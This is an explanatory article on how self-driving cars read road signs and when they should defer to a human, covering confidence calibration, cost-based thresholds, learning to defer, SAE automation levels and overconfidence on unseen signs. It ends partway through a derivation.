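# Autonomous driving and road-sign recognition: handing decisions to a human when the classifier is unsure, and the risk from unseen signs and objects

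## How a self-driving car reads a sign, and which humans it can turn to

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, including steering, braking, watching the road and reading signs. The sign-reading software learns from labelled photographs, and it outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each label. Designers can have the vehicle act on high-confidence labels and leave the rest to a human, which researchers call deferral. The human may be the driver in the seat or an assistant in a remote office.

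Deferring to a human can only work as well as the signal that triggers it. Road signs are useful for studying that signal because the law defines what each sign looks like and means, so researchers can count misreadings. Roads also have temporary signs, foreign variants and rare designs that may be missing from a classifier's training photographs.

### From the camera to the speed limit

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system from the chipmaker Qualcomm handles a sign, such as an 80 km/h speed limit, as the car approaches it. A detector searches each image and draws a box around every possible sign. At 200 metres the box may hold only 10 × 10 pixels, so the detector also uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The reflective coating on sign faces returns the laser light strongly,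 which makes a distant sign stand out from its background.

The software then crops the box out of the image. In the Qualcomm system, separate classifiers estimate whether something blocks the sign, whether its face is legible and whether it applies to the car's own path. A car that correctly reads a 50 sign on a parallel service road still gets the wrong limit, and confidence in the label doesn't indicate whether the car has made this mistake. The relevance test compares the sign's position with the lanes on a map. It found 89% of the relevant signs, but only 64% of the signs it marked as relevant were.

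The component that names the sign is the classifier, usually a neural network. It rescales the crop to a fixed size, passes it through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score for each label on its list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. If there are K labels and label i has the score $z_i$, the confidence in label i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

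Suppose the list has only three labels and the crop of the 80 sign produces the scores 4, 2 and 1:

| Label | Score z | e^z | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| 30 km/h | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| 60 km/h | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |
| Sum | | 64.71 | 1.000 |

The classifier outputs "80 km/h" with a confidence of 0.844. The confidences depend only on the gaps between the labels' scores, so subtracting 10 from each score, which turns 4, 2 and 1 into −6, −8 and −9, leaves them unchanged. The 0.844 therefore reflects how far "80" beat the other labels on the list, not how closely the image resembles an 80 sign. Designers have to check calibration separately, by testing whether labels with a confidence of 0.844 are right 84% of the time.

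A single frame is seldom enough to read a sign reliably, so a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one track per physical sign, and the software combines the readings. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed-limit reader for roadworks. For ordinary and digital limit signs, it accepts a value only after it has followed the sign for 15 frames, about a second at its usual frame rate, and at least 80% of the readings agree. In 35 minutes of driving, it never reported a wrong number and raised one false alarm, but it read only 53.85% of the limits (the published percentages fit 21 signs read and 18 missed). The sample is small, but it illustrates how a strict agreement rule tends to replace misreadings with omissions, which helps only if the car can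 get the limit from another source.

The vote can also be weighted to favour one kind of mistake over another. For traffic lights, *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues, 2025) weights three frames by recency (3, 2, 1) and the colours by danger (red 3, green 2, yellow 1). One red in the newest frame scores 9 and outvotes green in both older frames, which total 6. This bias is sensible, but the winning total no longer resembles a probability.

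A car may check its reading of a sign against a map. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers use cameras, maps or both for intelligent speed assistance, which warns or slows a human driver and is not an ADS. The system must determine the speed limit within two seconds of passing the sign. In a road test, it must have the right limit for at least 90% of the distance, counting only undamaged, uncovered signs in reasonable weather. When it cannot determine the limit and displays an assumed one, it must show a question mark beside the number, a simple form of deferral that tells the driver the limit is uncertain and leaves the decision to them.

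The European Commission (2021) says in the preamble that a real numerical sign should take precedence when it disagrees with the stored data. This makes sense because maps often lack temporary limits, as Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues note. However, it also means that a misread sign can replace a correct map entry. The selected value goes to the planner, the component that chooses the car's path and speed, and becomes the new maximum speed.

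### The label list is closed

Softmax gives the labels on a classifier's list probabilities that sum to 1, leaving none for "none of these". Schmidt and colleagues' sign-recognition system, made for a driving simulator, has labels for stop, yield and speed limits of 30, 60 and 90. None of these is correct for a 50 sign, but a pure classifier must still pick one. A network that detects and classifies in one pass could also output no bounding box, which avoids the wrong label but misses the sign.

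Designers can let a classifier handle objects outside its fixed list of signs in two ways. They can add an "unknown" class and train it on examples of things that are not known signs, though that class may cover little beyond the kinds of examples collected. Or they can add a rejection test that withholds the label when confidence is low or the image looks unlike the training data.

Much of this research uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of 51,840 cropped sign images in 43 classes, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues presented in *Man vs. Computer* in 2012. They started with about ten hours of daytime video and 70 classes, dropped short recordings and every class with fewer than nine usable signs, and kept 30 images of each remaining sign. The 27 classes they removed were mostly rare ones, which is reasonable for a contest between learning algorithms.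 But because every test image is already cropped to the sign and belongs to one of the 43 classes, a classifier never has to find a sign or deal with one that isn't on its list.

Within those limits the results were excellent. A committee of neural networks labelled 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly, against 99.22% for the best human and 98.84% for the average one. Two details bear on deferral:

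- More than 15% of the committee's error came from one physical sign, a right-of-way diamond so overexposed in half its images that the yellow centre had almost vanished. Frames of the same sign share the same glare or graffiti, so thirty frames are far from thirty independent votes.
- On speed limits the committee beat the best human, 99.47% to 98.32%. People struggled to tell digits apart at low resolution and made no such errors on signs with a distinctive shape. A person who receives only a small, blurred crop may add little, while one who can see the whole street has context that the test left out.

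*Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) still takes its sign images from this benchmark. Reported accuracy is lower on larger collections. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged sources from around the world into 454 classes. Their best model, which learned from images paired with text, reached 95.33% overall and 93.13% on crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels. A standard network, ResNet50, fell from 92.60% overall to 83.81% on the rarest classes. These figures are only loosely comparable with the German ones because the images and classes differ, but accuracy clearly falls first on rare signs. A classifier trained on 454 classes, like one trained on 43, can't correctly name a sign outside its list.

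### Three failures to keep apart

A classifier that has learned both "80" and "30" can still misread an 80 sign as 30, and its scores for the two may be close. A confidence threshold is best suited to this kind of error, which is also the kind the German benchmark counts.

**An unseen sign given a known label.** The sign's class was absent from the training data, so every available label is wrong. The classifier still assigns a label with a confidence score, which can be high, but the score only reflects how that label compares with the other wrong ones.

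If the detector misses an object, it draws no box, so there is no crop to classify and no confidence score to compare with a threshold. Lazar and colleagues report that their full system missed 0.49% of signs overall and 1.16% on highways. These rates are low, but they come from the company's own data and count only signs that human annotators had confirmed. They treat their night-time figure as a lower bound because distant signs are hard to verify in the dark.

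### Which human, and with what duty

Who could catch each failure depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the role the design expects of each party rather than by what they actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

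A Level 2 system, which is not an automated driving system (ADS), steers the car and controls its speed while a human supervises throughout. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver must monitor the surroundings and be ready to take control at any time. In principle, the driver can catch all three failures, including an undetected object, because the duty to look does not depend on a signal from the car.

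At Level 3 the ADS does the whole driving task within set conditions, and the person in the seat becomes a "fallback-ready user". Under SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, this person must respond in time to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving, and to failures in the vehicle itself, but need not watch for the system's oversights. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on vehicle safety, calls it a common misconception that the Level 3 driver must notice objects missed by a fault-free ADS. So if the detector overlooks something and the ADS issues no request, nobody has the job of noticing it.

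At Level 4 no one in the car has to take over. The ADS can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. SAE separates this from remote driving, in which the distant person steers and brakes in real time. According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026), the industry group 5GAA calls remote assistance "indirect control" and remote driving "direct control". *When Stopping Fails* (2026) stresses that advice has to reach the software in a form it can process safely and without ambiguity. One way to ensure this is to ask the assistant a narrow question. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car prompted a remote assistant to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered no, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School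 Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

If neither the ADS nor a human can continue the trip, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition. SAE's definition, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), amounts to a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. At Level 3 the human decides whether and how to reach that state, while at Level 4 the ADS must reach it alone. The United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global ADS regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, the regulation similarly distinguishes systems that need a fallback user from those that do not, and uses the term "mitigated" risk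 condition.

An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that the SAE wording on the minimal risk condition risks being circular. If the condition is whatever stop a given ADS can manage, then any system that halts in its traffic lane when the driver fails to respond would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. The essay proposes instead that the car should be expected to stop outside the travel lane unless the road or a mechanical breakdown prevents it. An ADS that loses its sensors in a collision with a deer and stops in the lane has failed by this standard, even if it could not have done better. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that even a stop that meets the definition may be unacceptable where it happens.

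The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, times of day and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. Under the SAE rules, as Brettin and colleagues describe them, fallback follows when the system leaves this domain or when a failure impairs its driving. On an ordinary street in clear weather, a car can be inside its domain with every component working and still have no correct label for an unseen sign, so any request to a human has to come from a further test in the software.

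## When should the car ask? Thresholds, costs and calibrated confidence

The simplest rule is for the car to ask a human whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a set threshold. A low threshold lets misreadings through, while a high one sends people many signs that the classifier had already read correctly. The right value depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the burden of answering a question.

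### Deriving the threshold

Let E be the average cost of acting on a wrong label, and D the cost of asking, which includes the human's time, the distraction and any delay. If the confidence p is calibrated, the label is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting on it costs (1 − p)E on average. Asking costs D, provided the human always answers correctly. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)E < D, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 1 - \frac{D}{E}$$

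Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper opened the field, according to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). Most papers set the cost of an error to 1 and call the cost of asking c, so the threshold becomes 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system accepts anything above 0.8, so a true figure of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. Confidence therefore has to be accurate near the threshold, but errors elsewhere matter much less. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost of asking can vary from case to case. It might be lower on an empty road than on a roundabout.

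Chow's rule is the special case in which whoever receives the question is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. Suppose instead that the human gets a share h of the answers wrong, and that the car acts on those answers at the same cost E. Asking now costs D + hE, and the condition for acting becomes

$$(1-p)E < D + hE, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 1 - \frac{D}{E} - h$$

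If E = 100 and D = 1, a misread sign is a hundred times worse than a question. The confidence threshold for acting without asking is then 0.99 with a perfect human and 0.97 with one who errs 2% of the time (h = 0.02). For a label with a confidence of 0.98, the expected loss is 2 from acting, 1 from asking the perfect human, and 3 from asking the fallible one, so the car should ask only if the human is perfect.

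Developers need to measure h on the blurred, faded and half-hidden signs that people would actually receive. If people misread a fifth of those, the threshold falls to 0.79. A developer who used clear photographs would overestimate h and set the threshold too high, so the car would hand over many decisions that it would have made better itself.

The threshold also determines how often the car asks for help. Suppose a car passes 120 relevant signs an hour and 3% of the readings fall below the threshold. The car would then make 3.6 requests an hour, or one about every 17 minutes. A stricter threshold that defers 8% would produce 9.6 an hour, or one about every six minutes. At the lower rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars would produce one request per second. These counts should be per physical sign, after the tracker has combined the frames, since otherwise one faded sign could trigger a dozen requests.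 D is unlikely to stay at 1 under such a load, because people who receive many needless alerts start to ignore them. D also rises steeply if the answer comes after the car has passed the sign, which is a real possibility given how long drivers take to respond.

In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues argue for estimating the cost of each kind of mistake and calculating the threshold from those costs, rather than adjusting the threshold until the car's behaviour looks right. Their reason is that people can usually estimate costs more easily than a probability threshold. Their example is a robot that must stop if something is in its path. If hitting an object costs three times as much as stopping for nothing, the robot should go only when the probability of an object is below 0.25. For automatic emergency braking in a car with a human driver,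 they reverse the costs, because a needless emergency stop is very costly and the driver can still brake if the system doesn't. The same confidence can therefore justify different actions in different products. They also warn that no choice of costs can compensate for a classifier whose probabilities are unreliable.

### Ranking signs and scoring them

The table shows invented results for 1,000 sign readings, sorted by confidence. The last two columns show what happens if the car accepts every label in a given row and the rows above it.

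| Confidence | Labels | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Coverage | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 500 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.015 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 300 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.040 | 80% | 4.6% |
| 0.70–0.90 | 150 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 95% | 8.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 50 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 100% | 10.7% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against coverage, the share of signs that the car decides itself. It shows how many errors a developer can avoid by deferring more. A developer with a fixed number of assistants can also use it to choose the coverage first and accept the resulting error rate. Mozannar and Sontag call this approach selective classification.

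Two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different curves. Grimmett and colleagues trained seven types of classifier to recognise traffic lights and tested them on 1,000 images of lights and 2,500 of background. The classifiers scored nearly the same on the usual accuracy measures, but the support vector machines and a boosting method, which settle on a single boundary between the classes, tended to make their mistakes with high confidence. Gaussian process classifiers, which average over many plausible boundaries, tended to make mistakes with low confidence, so a threshold could catch them, though it also caught more correct labels. These classifiers predate today's large networks, but the trade-off is the same.

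People who compile road-sign inventories used this idea early on. They drive a camera car, let software label the signs and then correct the list by hand, which used to mean checking every label. In *Robust Classification System with Reliability Prediction for Semi-Automatic Traffic-Sign Inventory Systems*, Hazelhoff, Creusen and de With (2013) added a test of whether each label was reliable. They compared a version based on the classifier's scores with one that matched each image against templates. The classifier labelled 92.7% of 8,159 signs correctly. The test marked more than 80% of those correct labels as reliable and none of the wrong ones, which left people to check about 25% of the signs.

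By these figures, all of the roughly 600 misreadings were among the 2,000 or so signs sent to a human, so nearly three in ten checks found a real mistake. That is a very good point on a risk-coverage curve. But zero errors among some 6,100 accepted signs is still consistent with a true error rate of about one in 2,000, and the rate could be higher if many of the images resemble each other. Deferring to a human is also easier in an office, where a clerk can look at a sign next week, than in a moving car, where the driver has seconds.

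The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the signs. Chow's rule needs more than that, because it compares the confidence itself with a ratio of costs. The usual check is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all bins, weighted by the number of labels in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

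Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in bin b and N is the total. For the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.015 + 0.3 × 0.040 + 0.15 × 0.100 + 0.05 × 0.100 = 0.0395. (Published studies usually use bins of equal width. The table has narrower ones near 1 because the threshold is there.)

The total calibration error can mislead anyone setting a threshold. The top bin has the smallest gap and contributes less than a fifth of the total, but with E = 100, D = 1 and a perfect human, the car accepts exactly the labels in that bin. These labels are wrong 2% of the time instead of the 0.5% that their confidence implies, so acting on them gives an average loss of 2, compared with 1 for asking. The gap of 0.015 therefore makes the car choose the worse option for half of all signs.

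### Temperature scaling

Wherever confidence and accuracy differ in the table, confidence is higher, which is typical of neural networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer errors. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, attributes this partly to the training loss, which keeps falling as the confidence in the correct label approaches 1. A network can therefore keep raising its confidence on the training images long after it has learned to label them correctly, and the excess confidence carries over to new images.

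The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

The 80 km/h sign with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 had a confidence of 0.844. Dividing the scores by T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.629. "80" is still the top label, so accuracy doesn't change. A T of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and because networks are commonly overconfident, the best T is usually above 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes. Developers find the best T using labelled images kept out of training. One method, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), picks the T that brings the average confidence closest to the share of correct labels.

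*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* called temperature scaling the simplest and fastest method it examined and, surprisingly, often the most effective. But the method does little for a classifier that ranks signs badly. With only two labels, dividing by T can't change the order of the images from most to least certain.

### What an average can hide

A single temperature corrects the classifier's average confidence, which can match its overall accuracy even when the confidence is too high or too low for particular classes. Suppose 1,000 signs all receive a confidence of 0.98. Of these, 900 are common signs, of which the classifier gets 891 right (99%). The other 100 belong to a rare class, of which it gets 89 right (89%). In total it gets 980 right, which matches the confidence, so the calibration error is zero. With a threshold of 0.97, the car acts on all of them. For the rare signs,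 acting costs an average of 11 per sign, whereas asking would have cost 3.

An older solution is to set a separate threshold for each class. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes earlier work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities contain significant errors and proposed several thresholds tied to the classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* instead gives each class its own temperature, so that confidence matches accuracy within each class.

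Both repairs need enough labelled examples of each class, and rare signs have the fewest. The car must also choose the class-specific temperature using the classifier's predicted label, because the true label is unknown on the road. If the classifier misreads a rare sign as "80", the car applies the temperature for 80 signs, which developers will have fitted mostly to real 80 signs. A low overall calibration error can also hide large errors at some confidence levels. According to *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), several refinements of temperature scaling reduce the overall error but leave the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy mostly uncorrected.

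Weather causes a similar problem. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The objects were cars, buses, trucks and people, not signs. For two of the detectors, calibration worsened in every kind of bad weather, so a temperature fitted on clear days would be wrong for both in those conditions. Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 0.20 in clear conditions to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

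The other three detectors, all from the YOLO family, had detection scores that fell by more than half at night, although their calibration error stayed below 0.03 throughout and was slightly lower at night than by day. The smallest of them found 49% of the buses in clear weather and 9% at night (the night figure is rough because it comes from only 57 buses). Calibration error doesn't reflect missed buses because it is calculated only from the boxes that a detector draws.

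Some newer methods set a temperature for each image. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) criticises the standard method for having only one adjustable number and describes variants in which a small neural network predicts the temperature from the classifier's raw scores for that image. Such a method could in principle lower confidence in rain without lowering it in sunshine, but the added network may also fail in conditions missing from its training data.

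### Learning where the human is better

So far h has been the same for all signs, but people recognize some signs better than others. In the German benchmark they struggled with speed limits but not with distinctively shaped signs, so it would make sense for the car to ask a human about distinctively shaped signs and let the classifier handle speed limits.

Learning to defer is a way to train a system to do this. The training data must include human answers as well as correct ones. For an image x with the true label y, let f(x) be the classifier's label and m the human's answer. A second function, r(x), equals 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides alone. Mozannar and Sontag look for the f and r that minimise

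$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] \;+\; \mathbb{1}[m \neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the error rate of the human and classifier together, counting each mistake against whichever of them made the decision. They prove that the best policy is to defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's top label. Their framework also allows a penalty for each question, and setting it to D/E gives the same threshold as before, 1 − D/E − h(x), except that h now depends on the image.

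A computer can't minimise this formula directly, because a small change in the network usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and so gives training no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "ask" as one more label with its own raw score. The training loss then has two parts:

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{ask}}$$

The first part of the loss rewards a high score for the correct label. The second rewards a high score for "ask", but only on images the human labelled correctly. They show that minimising this loss leads to the optimal policy if the network is flexible enough.

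One could also train the classifier and a model of the human separately, and then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag give an example of how this can fail. The data contain two groups, the human is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can draw only a straight line between labels. Trained alone, the classifier fits a compromise between the groups and handles neither well. Training it together with the deferral function sends the larger group to the human and fits the classifier to the smaller one. Joint training should help most when the network is small or the data are scarce. A carmaker may still prefer to keep a classifier that it has already tested. For that case, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds a rule to a fixed classifier that defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the human's by a set amount. According to *Learning to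 Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022), if several people could answer, such as a driver and a remote assistant, the best policy is to follow whichever of them, or the classifier, is most likely to be right.

All of this relies on human accuracy staying the same between training and use, and there is evidence that it doesn't. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick also found nine people in an image-labelling project who had passed its attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. If h rose by 11 percentage points, as in the mammogram study, from 0.02 to 0.13, the threshold in the earlier example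 would fall from 0.97 to 0.86.

Their remedy is to feed the human's recent record of right and wrong answers into the deferral function. This beat standard learning to defer in three tasks, although the tests used simulated humans, some with accuracy curves taken from real people. Someone has to check afterwards whether each answer was right. A remote-assistance centre could do this from recordings, but it's harder to see who would grade a driver's answers during a trip.

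Deferral may change h. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) points out that these systems tend to defer the harder minority classes disproportionately, so people see long runs of similar cases, which can bias their answers. An assistant who has just confirmed twenty faded roadworks signs may be quicker to take the next sign for another one. Measuring human accuracy on a random mix of signs would not reveal this bias.

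### Do better-timed questions help?

Real tests of learned requests for help are still rare in driving, but Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, ran one with a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site. Twenty people supervised it in three ten-minute sessions while checking photographs of objects it had found. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it used fixed thresholds, asking for help when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10. In the third it used a policy, learned from simulated missions, that estimated how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

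| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy asked less often and achieved more. Its alerts clustered in cases where the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to be useful. The policy learned from experience the same comparison that the formula with h calculates from stated costs. More than a third of its alerts still achieved nothing. The results don't transfer directly to a car, since a robot stuck in a field can wait safely for an answer.

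An uncertain car could also drive more carefully instead of asking a human. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. A software agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind other vehicles, controlling only the throttle and brake. The researchers erased some vehicles from the map that served as the agent's view of the road. They trained one agent without any information about the erasures and another with an exact signal of which kind of erasure was in effect.

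The uninformed agent, which had no signal, drove defensively all the time. The informed agent kept further back when the signal indicated a missing vehicle ahead and closed up when the view was complete. In the test that mixed all conditions, its runs took 2,516 time steps on average, against 3,818 for the uninformed agent. The paper concludes that the informed agent generally finishes its task faster while accounting for risks. However, the appendix shows that the informed agent completed only 33% of its runs in the mixed test, 25 percentage points less than the uninformed agent, and that it also completed fewer in each of the other four tests. Some of the time saved may come from runs that ended early in a collision.

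With only one trained agent of each kind, the difference could be partly due to chance in training. But the signal was perfect, unlike any real uncertainty estimate, and the agent used it to drive faster, though its reward did favour speed. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that access to a confidence score alone will make a driving agent safer.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible label

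When a car can't tell whether a sign reads 30 or 80, it has a third option besides accepting the top label and asking. It can drive as though the limit were 30. Grimmett and colleagues use a standard formula from decision theory that covers all three options, in which the expected cost of an action a is the sum of its costs under each possible label, weighted by probability:

$$L(a) = \sum_i L(a, C_i)\,p(C_i)$$

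Suppose the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.90 to "80" and 0.10 to "30". Driving at 80 under a 30 limit costs 100, as before, and asking a human who errs 2% of the time costs 3. Driving at 30 under an 80 limit costs 2 on a quiet road, mostly in lost time. On a fast, busy road it might cost 20, because the drivers behind don't expect a car to slow to 30.

| Action | Expected cost, quiet road | Expected cost, busy fast road |
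|---|---|---|
| Drive at 80 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
| Drive at 30 | 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.90 × 20 = 18 |
| Ask | 3 | 3 |

On the quiet road, driving at the lower limit is the best choice even though that limit is probably wrong, so the car doesn't need to ask. This will usually be so, because a car at 80 has about seven times the kinetic energy of one at 30, while driving too slowly mostly wastes time. But on the busy road, the lower limit is the worst of the three choices. Asking is best there if the answer can arrive in time. If it can't, the car might slow gradually while the tracker collects more frames, which avoids hard braking and gives the classifier closer images of the sign.

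The costs here are invented, though published severity ratings of sign confusions could supply better ones. Some signs also have no cautious reading. If the car can't tell "keep left" from "keep right", neither is safer in general. In Germany, a round blue sign with a 30 on it sets a minimum speed, so slowing down is the wrong response.

The car also needs a list of the labels that are still plausible. *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (2020) builds one for German signs by recognising attributes such as shape, colour and individual digits, and keeping every class that fits them. It accepts the classifier's label only if no other class remains. A red ring with an unclear first digit followed by a 0 would leave several speed limits, and a car could take the lowest instead of rejecting them all. Conformal prediction, as Penso describes it, returns a set of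 labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. That guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and it is again an average, so the sets could be wrong far more often for a rare sign. If the classifier has no class for the sign, neither method can include the true label.

A racing car built for a student competition has used a related approach on a real track. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort the track ahead into seven types, from a hard left to a hard right. The classifier could also output a set of types, such as "medium left or hard left". The car slowed according to the classifier's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. When entropy was below 2.2, the car kept to the requested speed. As entropy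 rose, it dropped to 90%, 80% and then 60% of that speed, and it cut the throttle at 2.6.

On a normal lap, the car slowed briefly at the more complex bends. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for long stretches and nearly stopped several times. These thresholds are lenient. With seven labels, entropy can't exceed about 2.8 bits, and 2.2 bits corresponds to between four and five equally likely bends, so the car kept its full speed until the classifier was close to guessing. The published speed traces show that the car became more cautious, but not that it had fewer accidents. The car also had no traffic behind it, which removed the main danger of slowing down.

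### Driving networks that never name the sign

End-to-end driving networks turn camera images directly into a path or a steering command. A 30 sign may influence the path, but the network doesn't output a label for the sign, so there is nothing to score and no obvious question to ask a human.

One substitute is the spread of the output. A network can produce a range of steering angles instead of a single value, and Manchingal and colleagues mention earlier work that estimates this kind of uncertainty in real time. Developers can also train several networks separately and measure how far their paths diverge. Either number could be compared with a threshold, as a confidence score is, but it measures how much the outputs vary rather than whether they are correct. The spread is wide when there are two good routes around a parked van, and it may be very narrow when a network has missed a 30 sign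 and plans a path at 80.

Calibration is also harder to define, because a situation can have many acceptable paths. A developer could test whether a careful human driver's path falls within the network's 90% range nine times in ten. But most driving involves no critical sign, so a network could pass this test and still ignore an occasional speed limit.

Another substitute is to run a sign classifier beside the driving network. The racing car has a similar structure, in which one part of the software plans a path from the positions of the cones and a separate classifier adjusts the speed. In a road car, the classifier would provide a label with a confidence. If the driving network planned to travel at 70 km/h just after the classifier had confidently read "30", the car would have a reason to slow down or ask. This brings back the threshold and calibration problems of an ordinary sign reader,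 but it also gives the human a question they can answer.

The software could also predict its own results, as Jiang and colleagues' robot did when it estimated how much progress it would make without help. For a car, the training examples might come from test drives in which a safety driver had to step in. This approach suits failures that are visible at once, such as a car stuck behind a delivery van. A missed speed limit often has no immediate consequence, so unless the safety driver notices the sign, the drive will be recorded as a success.

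## Why confidence fails on signs the classifier has never seen

A confidence threshold works only if the classifier's mistakes tend to come with low confidence. Confidence is often low when the classifier misreads a known sign, but ordinary training does nothing to lower it for signs whose class was missing from the training data.

A network trained only on 30 and 80 signs can tell them apart by whether the left side of the first digit is closed. A 60 also has a closed left side, so the network would give it a high score for "80" and a low one for "30", and softmax would turn the gap into high confidence in "80". Training could not have corrected this, because every training image was a 30 or an 80. Checking the whole digit would have been safer, but it would not have reduced training errors.

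### Confidence can rise with distance from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem can get worse as inputs become less like the training data. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's raw score is a linear function of the pixel values.

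Multiplying every pixel value of an image by a growing number α moves the input outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter one it has left, and there are finitely many, so it eventually stays in a single region. From then on, each label's score changes at a constant rate, and the score with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires that no two labels have identical rates in that region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

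Suppose that in the outermost region the score for "80" is 0.5α + 1 and the score for "30" is 0.3α + 2. The lead of "80" is then 0.2α − 1:

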